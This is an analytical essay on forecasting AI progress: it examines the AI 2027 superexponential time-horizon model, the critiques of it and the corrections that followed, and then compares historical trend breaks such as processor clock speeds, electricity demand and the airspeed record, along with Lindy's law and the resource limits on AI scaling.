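Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That adds 28 months on the exponential but only 8 on the superexponential.

The full model makes three adjustments to these dates. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with AI research. This last adjustment applies to every curve, so even the "exponential" curve accelerates in calendar time. The simulation draws most of the inputs at random from ranges and repeats the calculation many times.

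This model had a median of 2027 with either forecaster's inputs, but after allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Kokotajlo's was also 2028. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title odd because, on the authors' own medians, the forecast would turn out wrong just before people needed the warning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points out that the authors had written in a footnote that the scenario shows "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely year.

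The team also chose 2027 before building the model. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland describes the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Choosing the date first is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they tuned the model to produce 2027. Building the model also moved Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

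### A curve with a built-in end

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T0, and each later one takes a fraction a less than the one before. The first n doublings then take

t = T0 × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)) = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − a·t/T0) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon starts at H0 and has doubled n times, so it is H0 × 2^n, or

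H(t) = H0 × (1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

When a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the curve is a hyperbola like von Foerster's, with k = 6.6 instead of roughly 1. It becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T0/a. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, that is 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028.

T0/a does not depend on the starting horizon H0 or the threshold. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal reports that a Reddit user tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes exponential runs, in which the extra 36 doublings take over 13 years. On the superexponential curve, those doublings delay reaching Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months.

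Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, answer that the test changes only one of the two inputs it should change. In their view, the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would start with a much longer doubling time. This is a good answer, because following the curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years, and the curve then takes about 160 years to reach infinity.

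But the superexponential curve also makes the forecast depend more heavily on knowing where on the curve AI stood in March 2025, because it requires a value for a as well as for the doubling time, T0. METR's doubling times of seven and 3.5 months put infinity 70 and 35 months away, a difference of nearly three years. An exponential is just as sensitive to T0, since the same two values put Jurkovic's threshold 70 and 35 months away, but it doesn't need a.

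### How little the past says about a

The pseudonymous titotal, a computational physicist, published the critique in June 2025 after working through the forecast's code. One of its main objections is that Lifland and Jurkovic fixed a at 10% in every run, without a range or an explanation. If a is 5%, the curve reaches infinity in September 2032 instead of December 2028, and if a is 15%, it does so in September 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the choice had been crude: "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable" (0.9 is 1 − a). When he later used a range of values for a, the model's median moved by only a month, so fixing the value had mainly hidden uncertainty.

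To see how well past data determine the curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's measurements. One was the forecast's own curve, which fitted best with a shrinkage of 8.4%, and the other accelerated more gently. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the horizon was infinite on the forecast's curve and a few months on the other.

The critique ends with six curves, each of which fits the data if the forecaster ignores some of the points for a plausible reason. The table shows when each curve predicts a superhuman coder, though titotal doesn't endorse any of them.

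| Story | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with help from AI research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

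Lifland and Kokotajlo agree with this part of the critique and say that it would have fit on their own blog. But they see the number of curves that fit the data as a reason to choose between them by argument, whereas titotal would have kept to METR's plain exponential because there were only 11 data points.

The critique also found that the median version of AI 2027's curve, when run backwards, missed METR's earlier measurements and implied that AI in 2022 had been slowing research down. This came largely from a bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's estimate, 8.5 by the time there is a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole factor, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. Correcting the bug delays the median by nine months.

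With the bug fixed, the superexponential matches past horizons much better and the exponential matches them worse. The authors admit that the match is partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing. The match is also weak evidence. On titotal's figures, GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds in 2020. Without any speed-up from AI, the superexponential takes 69 months to get from there to 15 minutes, and an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time takes 40. The real gap between GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 57 months, roughly midway between the two estimates. The authors doubt that a 2-second horizon means much.

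### Whether long tasks get easier to extend

The case for the superexponential therefore rests on arguments about AI. In April 2025 the forecasters suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the later step takes a little over 60% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubts that the later step is easier for language models, which learn from examples, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long ones.

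The forecasters had also cited the faster growth since 2024 and a claim that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. The faster growth could equally be a new steady rate or a one-time gain. And titotal pointed out that earlier releases make progress between public models look faster than it was, which weakens the case for acceleration. The forecasters dropped the claim about releases and agreed that the faster growth was not strong evidence of acceleration.

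Lifland and Kokotajlo argue more fully in their reply that very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, and that a fact needed for one task seldom helps with another. Very long tasks depend on what they call long-horizon agency, which means making plans, splitting the work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills are needed many times in nearly every long project. An AI that improves at them should therefore improve at many long tasks at once, so later doublings should take less progress than earlier ones.

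This is the best argument for the curve because it gives a reason for acceleration that doesn't depend on a few recent data points. But it gives little indication of when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland's coding experience suggests to him that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, yet the curve applies the same 10% from 15-minute tasks onward. To test this, he estimated how hard various doublings were before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that it accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that fitted better and was as simple, so he kept the original.

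The other argument is that an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. If such an AI can exist after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must reach infinity in finite time, which an exponential never does. The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long people take to do them. The AI only has to do what people can do, efficiently enough, so an infinite horizon wouldn't mean that it could solve every problem. In April 2025 the forecasters said it was unclear whether AI would ever reach an infinite horizon. titotal noted that they weren't willing to endorse the argument then, but by December it was one of their two main reasons.

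A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. The objection is strong because an exponential reaches such a horizon fairly soon. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours of work, and a horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months passes that in about January 2032. The horizon could therefore grow exponentially through every length that matters to an employer and rise abruptly only afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that this is conceivable but think so abrupt a change is less likely than a gradual one.

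### An explicit flawed model or an unstated guess

In the critique, titotal argues that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a demonstrated fit to data, and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AI forecasts as too speculative is in effect assuming that AI won't upend the profession for a long time. Someone who plans for extreme uncertainty still has to make an assumption about timing, because giving each of the next thousand years an equal chance of bringing that change leads to very different choices from giving some weight to the short timelines common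 at AI companies.

The dispute supports the AI 2027 team's case for making the model explicit, because nobody can test a forecaster's unstated guess by changing its assumptions. Because the team had published the code, titotal could find a nine-month error, and a second critic, Peter Johnson, prompted larger changes. The project paid each of them $500. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero while trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

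An explicit model can also make a guess look like a measurement. The second of the two models, which Lifland preferred, starts from scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans. But the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement instead of this estimate. Jurkovic's most likely date was well before the range the fit gave. The authors had listed these dates, but agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly and that the RE-Bench step served little purpose.

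The best-known chart from AI 2027 had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a curve on which, according to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. The curve didn't come from the simulation, which used 10%. Months later, the authors found that a bug had also given the curve the wrong shape. They apologised and revised the chart. They also pointed out that the real model predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the chart, so new results would have looked like stronger support for the real model.

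In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". This is fair, because the date in the superexponential model depends almost entirely on T0 and *a*. METR's data constrain T0 only loosely, and *a* is a judgement about skills that no AI had yet shown.

### The forecast since April 2025

Correcting the model's errors moved the forecast to a later date. The first model assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would also double the speed of progress. But the easiest improvements get used up, so each further gain takes more research. A correction for this in May 2025 added 13 months to the forecast. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

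On 31 December 2025 the group published a new model with a new milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times as fast and as numerous as the engineers. AI Productivity (2026), a news site, reports Lifland's median forecasts for the milestone.

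| Forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | not given |
| April 2025, overall view | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| Time-horizon model with all corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 | not given |
| December 2025, new model | Automated coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |

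The change in April came partly from switching to METR's enlarged set of tasks, which had already shortened METR's own doubling times. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence.

Over the same period, Lifland became more convinced of the superexponential. He told AXRP that he now gives it about 90% and that his belief is "not really sensitive to the past data". The new model still gives later dates than the first, largely because it assumes much less help from AI research before the automated coder arrives.

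The new model also makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon takes about 8% less growth in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale) than the one before. The curve still reaches infinity after a fixed amount of growth in effective compute, but it gets there later if investment in computing slows. This is an improvement, because a trend in calendar time assumes that spending and research staff will keep growing at their recent rates.

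The value of a is still a judgement. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately fit the same data with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lowering a from 10% to just under 2% in the original formula is enough to produce that date. Lifland said the problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and what its levels mean.

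The AI Futures Project has also compared actual events with the scenario. It estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and its preliminary figure by July 2026 was 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, and at 75% it would arrive in late 2027.

These grades measure speed and are very weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Running the superexponential at 65% of its speed lengthens the first doubling time from 4.5 months to 6.9 and moves the date when the curve reaches infinity to December 2030, but a stays at 10%. If real growth were exponential while the scenario accelerated, the grade should fall over time. It rose instead, which is slight evidence for acceleration, though the later figure is preliminary and the scenario had barely begun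 to accelerate by then.

METR's results can't yet show which curve fits better, either. If speedups from AI-assisted research are left out, the exponential predicts an 80% time horizon of 82 minutes in February 2026, and the superexponential predicts 95 minutes. METR measured about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, on a changed set of tasks and with a wide margin of error. The two predictions don't differ by a factor of two until October 2026.

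Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that 50% horizons are already well into superexponential growth. However, the steeper straight line that fitted best in Epoch AI's hindcasts has a constant doubling time, so the horizon it projects never becomes infinite.

Before the two curves had clearly separated, METR's tasks became too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Lifland hoped to rely more on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the people who use it. But he told AXRP that uplift was also getting harder to measure, because few people were willing to work without AI for comparison.

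## What makes a trend bend, and whether the bend can be seen coming

Lifland couldn't tell from METR's data whether AI progress will accelerate, so he relied on an argument about causes. Anyone who expects a trend to slow needs such an argument too. Growth can run into a physical limit, each further step can take more resources than the last, or buyers can stop wanting more. Processor clock speeds, research on computer chips and American electricity demand illustrate these causes, and there is good data on all three.

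### Clock speeds and the voltage that stopped falling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, at up to 740 kilohertz. By November 2002, Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.06 gigahertz (GHz), an increase of 12 doublings in 31 years. The last of those doublings took two years, according to AnandTech. In the next two and a half years, the top speed of the Pentium 4 rose only about 25%, to 3.8 GHz.

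The trend had depended on a result that Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and width and lower the voltage in proportion. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise by a factor of 1.43. Power per transistor falls to 0.49, and so does the area it occupies. Twice as many transistors then fit on the same chip, each switching faster, and the chip gives off no more heat than before. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor doesn't fall at all, and the chip gives off twice the heat.

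The supply voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on above a certain voltage, and below it a small current still gets through. If designers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower this turn-on voltage to keep the transistor fast, and the leakage then rises exponentially. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, imply that lowering the turn-on voltage by 0.16 volts multiplies the leakage by 100. How steeply the leakage rises depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. Horowitz and colleagues report that the supply voltage fell in step with transistor size from the mid-1990s until it reached about 1.3 volts, and barely fell after that.

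Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed by dividing the work into ever shorter steps. Power per unit of area had risen 30-fold in about two decades. The Pentium 4 at 3.8 GHz used up to 115 watts, and AnandTech puts the share lost to leakage at 35% to 50%.

Dennard had pointed out the voltage problem in his original paper, so engineers knew the cause of the stall thirty years in advance, but their forecasts of clock speeds were still far too high.

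| Forecast | Year it was for | Clock speed forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 250 megahertz | 1.5 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 2010 | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2002 | 2010 | 15 GHz | under 4 GHz |

The outcomes are for Intel's desktop processors. The first two forecasts appear in Pat Gelsinger's *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), and the roadmap's figure comes from Kahng (2002). IT World Canada reported the last forecast from a speech in Tokyo by Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief technology officer.

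Gelsinger's 2001 paper also diagnoses the problem well. It extends the trends in transistors, chip size and frequency to 2008, finds that the power needed would be "excessive and prohibitively large", and recommends putting several processors on one chip, as Intel later did. Yet it ends with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. Intel's supposedly bold forecast of 1989 had been too low by a factor of six, which made too much caution look like the usual mistake. The industry had also already overcome one power crisis in the 1980s, when chip makers switched to a type of circuit called CMOS that cut a processor's power use roughly tenfold.

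By 2002, Gelsinger was forecasting fivefold growth in eight years, or a doubling every 3.4 years. He had allowed for a slowdown, but the actual one was far more severe. Two years later, Intel gave up its 4 GHz chip and turned to designs with two processors, as Silicon Semiconductor reported at the time. Even then, AnandTech wrote that the leakage was "not going to stop progress" and expected better materials to contain it.

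The stall affected one measure of computing while others kept growing. Gelsinger had also forecast a billion transistors per processor by 2010, and chips reached that number. Horowitz (2014) finds that transistor counts kept growing exponentially throughout, while the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows clock speed and power levelling off together. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. An Intel engineer quoted by AnandTech estimated that two small processors could deliver 70% to 80% more performance, compared with 40% more for a single processor of the same total size. Software gets that gain only if its work can be divided between the processors.

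Forecasts of overall computing power had counted on both trends. Kurzweil's yearly doubling combined cheaper transistors with faster ones, and without the gain in speed his doubling time rises from 1.04 years to 1.6. That delays his threshold for one human brain, 23 doublings away in 2005, by 13 years, and his threshold for all human brains, 56 doublings away, by 31. (Specialised chips and better processor designs could recover some of that.)

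His 2005 book also charts clock speeds to 2016. The source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, attributes the points from 2001 onwards to the 2002 update of the industry roadmap, so the last decade of that exponential was a forecast by an industry that planned around exponential growth.

### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Transistor counts kept doubling because companies kept spending more to double them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They use a simple identity:

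growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided it by the average pay of male college graduates to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year, so each researcher's productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

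The factor depends on which spending counts as research on chips. Other reasonable definitions give 8, 11 and 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. Even if the factor is 8, costs grew rapidly while the trend stayed a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. By its count, chips had become tens of millions of times denser, so the next doubling would add tens of millions of times as much density as the first, and it should surprise no one that this takes 25 times as many people. That is a fair complaint about the paper's title, but it changes little for a forecaster, because extending the line means assuming that density will keep doubling every two years, which still requires the additional people.

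The figures also suggest what would happen if the money stopped growing. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity fell so fast because research effort grew so fast, using up the easier ideas. Suppose, then, that productivity depends only on the density already reached. If the number of researchers froze, the growth rate t years later would be

35% / (1 + 0.068 × t)

The doubling time would lengthen by about seven weeks a year, from two years to four over roughly 15 years. A freeze in research would hardly show in the chip data for several years, though an analyst who followed research budgets would see it at once.

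### Electricity after 1973

American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles it every ten years. Utilities have to start building power stations long before they need them, and most utilities planned by extending the trend. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that these simple forecasts left out economic growth and the price of electricity. From 1973 to 1982, electricity use grew by 2.6% a year. Nine years of growth at the old rate would have put demand in 1982 about 47% above its actual level.

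Utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, and they cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 they had ordered since 1975. By then they had spent almost $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on 26 abandoned sites. The best-known failure was in Washington State, where a public power agency stopped work on two reactors that were 26% and 17% complete and then defaulted on $2.2 billion of bonds, according to Power Magazine (2018). Some of the plants that were finished stood idle, and utilities' spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of around 37%.

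The demand forecasts were only partly to blame. Nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much to build, in real terms, as those completed in 1971, and utilities' finances were deteriorating anyway. Some of the cancelled plants would have been bad investments even if demand had kept growing.

The bend was easier to see in prices than in demand. Electricity had been getting cheaper in real terms for 20 years, which helps explain why its use grew about twice as fast as the economy in the 1960s. Prices then rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982. A planner in 1973 couldn't have known how long the rise would last, but anyone who asked why people kept buying more electricity would have had a reason to doubt the 7%.

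Few forecasters changed course quickly. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, cut its projected growth rate every year from 1974 and was still too high every time. The "fan" is the shape the successive forecasts make when drawn on one chart. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that forecasters missed the economic slowdown and either expected prices to fall again or underestimated how strongly customers would react to them. According to NREL, an American energy laboratory, some groups in the late 1970s were still projecting growth of 6% a year, about double the rate of the 1980s.

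They then overcorrected. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reports that the council admitted its later projections had been substantially too low but still forecast growth of 1.9% a year, well below the rate of the previous ten years.

A forecast can stay accurate for many years before the trend bends, as a United Nations forecast of world electricity demand did. It assumed growth of just over 7% a year from the 1950s to 1975, and its figure for 1975 was 7% too low, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Its figure for 2000 was almost 49% too high, because the growth rate it assumed for the last quarter of the century was nearly two percentage points above the actual rate.

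### When nobody pays for the next technology

Kurzweil argues that when an old technology reaches limits of this kind, a new one takes over. The airspeed record is a good test of this claim because it supported him for decades. Propeller aircraft approached their limit in the 1940s, and jets replaced them. The record stood at about 975 kilometres per hour in November 1945, and in July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane raised it to about 3,530. Nobody has broken it since. If the record had kept doubling roughly every 17 years, as it did between those dates, it would now be close to 29,000 kilometres per hour, fast enough to orbit the Earth.

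Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau to the limits of the last type of engine and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second reason matters more for Kurzweil's argument, because a new technology has to be worth its cost to someone, and the history of earlier successors doesn't guarantee that the next one will be. A faster technology already existed in the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, which exceeded 7,000 kilometres per hour in 1967. But a rocket plane that flies for a few minutes is no use to an airline, and governments found other ways to spy on each other.

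Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who says that people around 1950 judged the future by improvements in transport speed, but the big improvements came from computers instead. Someone who extrapolated transport speed in 1950 would have been wrong, even if they correctly predicted that technology would keep advancing quickly.

### Levelling-off that didn't come

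An Astral Codex Ten essay collects cases of the opposite mistake, expecting a bend that doesn't come. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed yearly additions of solar power staying about flat or falling slightly. (The essay credits a "World Energy Organization", a misreading of the initials WEO.) Actual additions grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to nearly 600 in 2024, doubling about every 2.7 years.

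Assuming level yearly additions implies that growth has just peaked, which on an S-curve happens at the inflection point. Successive editions therefore put the inflection point at about the time of publication, an error that grows quickly when additions double in under three years. In the agency's partial defence, it presents these figures as scenarios based on government policies and says they aren't forecasts. But policies kept changing as panels got cheaper, and the scenarios left out that feedback.

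The United Nations' fertility projections have a similar record. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, successive editions projected that the fall would slow soon after publication, but rates kept dropping. The UN had a reason to expect a slowdown, since fertility in several European countries had partly recovered after a deep fall. Birth rates also can't go below zero, so the decline has to flatten at some point. South Korea's decline may have flattened after the rate reached 0.72 children per woman in 2023. The mistake was to expect, in one edition after another, that the flattening would begin almost immediately.

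These cases don't show which mistake is more common. The essay's examples were chosen to show S-curves called too early, and anyone could compile a similar list of the opposite mistake from clock speeds, electricity and flying cars. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of cost forecasts are better evidence because they weren't chosen to show either mistake, and they show only a slight tendency for trends to slow at long horizons.

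The forecasters could have checked whether the cause of the growth was still operating. Solar power was spreading because panels were getting cheaper, and their price kept falling. Electricity had also been getting cheaper, but its price began to rise around 1970. Chip voltages stopped falling a few years before clock speeds stalled.

### Lindy's law

Some trends have no known cause to check. For these, Scott Alexander offered a rule on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 that he calls Lindy's law, which is that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. He illustrates it with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, arriving just before the next one would be an astonishing coincidence.

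The formula follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. Suppose a trend has run for T years and will last L years in total. The share of its life already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next s years if L is less than T + s, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + s). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

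The formula gives AI's trend, which has lasted seven years since 2019, a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting another seven. Alexander calls seven years the average, but it is the median. The formula allows such long survivals that the average is infinite. It also leaves a 5% chance that the trend ends within about four months and a 5% chance that it lasts more than another 133 years, so it rules out very little.

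The rule also predicts a change in the trend's shape, which could be a speed-up. Reading the 22% as the chance that AI progress stalls assumes that every change will be a slowdown.

A trend has a clear starting date when an identifiable event began it, such as the first case in an epidemic or the launch of a product. Growth picked out from a chart seldom has one. In 1960, for example, von Foerster and his students thought that world population had followed one curve for two thousand years, which by Lindy's law gave it a 0.5% chance of breaking within a decade. The fast modern curve began only around 1800, and counting from then raises the chance to 6%. The growth rate did peak within the decade.

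For AI, a forecaster could start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and get 12.5% instead of 22%. The start date should match the fit window. On METR's trend since 2024, AI reaches a work-year at 80% reliability in September 2028. In May 2026 that trend was two years and four months old and had to last another two years and four months, so its chance under Lindy's law was 50%. On the slower trend since 2019, the date is November 2031, and the chance that the trend lasts until then is 57%. The faster trend gives a much earlier date but is no more likely to last until then.

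The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has become impressive or has begun to look shaky.

When a known cause will limit a trend within the forecast period, that knowledge should override Lindy's law. If an epidemic has doubled every week for seven weeks and infected 30% of a town, it has an even chance under Lindy's law of doubling weekly for seven more. But it can't double twice more, because that would take more people than the town has. In 2002 the clock-speed trend was 31 years old, so by the same rule it had a 94% chance of surviving two more years. An engineer with Gelsinger's power chart had good reason to put the chance much lower.

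Alexander accepts this, and says that critics who expect AI to level off should either give a model of what drives it or accept the default. That is reasonable, but the default gives only even odds that the trend will continue over seven years, so anyone who is more confident than that in its continuing also needs a model.

### What AI growth uses up

Some AI progress has known causes. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow about threefold a year. Better chips can supply only some of the growth in computing power, and the rest requires more spending. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending on the largest training runs has to grow by a factor of 2.1 a year. If chips also do twice as much work per watt every two years, electricity use grows by the same factor.

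The table starts from an invented training run that costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts.

| Years later | Computing power | Cost of the run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 times | $9.5 billion | 0.95 gigawatts |
| 6 | 729 times | $91 billion | 9 gigawatts |
| 9 | about 20,000 times | $870 billion | 87 gigawatts |

A large nuclear plant supplies a little over one gigawatt, and all the power stations in the United States had a combined capacity of 580 gigawatts in 1982. A company might find the electricity and money for the first row, and conceivably for the second. The third would require more revenue than any single product has ever earned. On these assumptions, money and electricity run short long before computing reaches any physical limit. The builders of a faster aircraft met the same kind of obstacle.

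Fast growth makes this limit easier to date than most. If spending grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, it rises tenfold in about three years. So even if an analyst can estimate only that investors will stop somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion per run, the bend comes between about six and nine years after the $1 billion run. If computing power grows fivefold a year instead of threefold, spending has to grow 3.5-fold a year, and the bend comes between about 3.7 and 5.5 years after that run.

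If spending leveled off, progress would slow but not stop. Suppose that AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, as in the AI Futures Project's newer model. When computing power and efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would raise computing power by 41% a year, and effective compute would grow a little over fourfold. On a logarithmic scale that is about two-thirds of the old rate, so a doubling time of four months would become six. AI would reach a time horizon of one work-year months or a few years later, not decades later. The slowdown would be worse if researchers need ever more computing power for the experiments that improve their algorithms.

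Forecasters who model these inputs generally think that companies can sustain the present growth for a few more years by building data centres, according to an Astral Codex Ten essay. They disagree about what happens after that, because AI might by then be speeding up its own development. The essay also lists things nobody can model well, such as how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data and why larger models work better at all. Lindy's law may be the best available guide for these, but even if they continue to support growth, a shortage of power stations could still limit it.

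If ideas in AI get harder to find at anything like the rate they did in semiconductors, algorithmic efficiency can keep tripling only while research effort keeps growing. Companies have so far supplied that effort mostly by hiring people, who are expensive and slow to train. AI systems that do research could supply far more of it, but research that has to wait for human review, as Anthropic's code did, can't grow as fast as the number of AI systems doing it.

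## Why forecasters settle on a date, and how the dates have fared

People can repeat a year much more easily than a probability distribution. Von Foerster's eleven-year range became a single day, and *AI 2027* is named for a year earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge says in the abstract that humanity will have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Further on, he gives a range that is more informative but harder to quote, writing that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

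### How a date outlasts its reasons

Vinge had a good reason for naming calendar years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Anyone can check a forecast for 2030 when that year arrives, whereas people can keep repeating "thirty years from now" without ever being proved wrong.

Vinge based the range largely on the steady growth of computing power, although experts disagreed widely about how much AI would need. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others thought the gap might be as large as a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers close the smaller gap in 2007 and the larger one in 2042. Vinge acknowledged that if the larger gap was right, there might be no Singularity at all, but his range ends 12 years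 before 2042.

In 2003 Vinge added notes to the essay, which are included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He wrote that the range still seemed reasonable. He also gave what he now thought was the strongest argument against a Singularity, that programmers may be unable to organise so much computing power into anything superhuman. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises at most with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Exponentially better chips would then improve software by at most a fixed amount each year.

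That law would remove most of the basis for Vinge's dates. He didn't say he believed it, and ten uneventful years were no reason to abandon a range with 27 years left. Still, he kept the same dates after finding a better objection than any he had considered in 1993.

Once a forecaster publishes a date, people also judge later events against it. The AI Futures Project still measures progress as a percentage of the pace in its 2025 scenario, though its members have changed their own forecasts several times. This is useful for scoring the scenario, but it keeps people asking whether AI is ahead of or behind a schedule that the project's members no longer expect it to follow.

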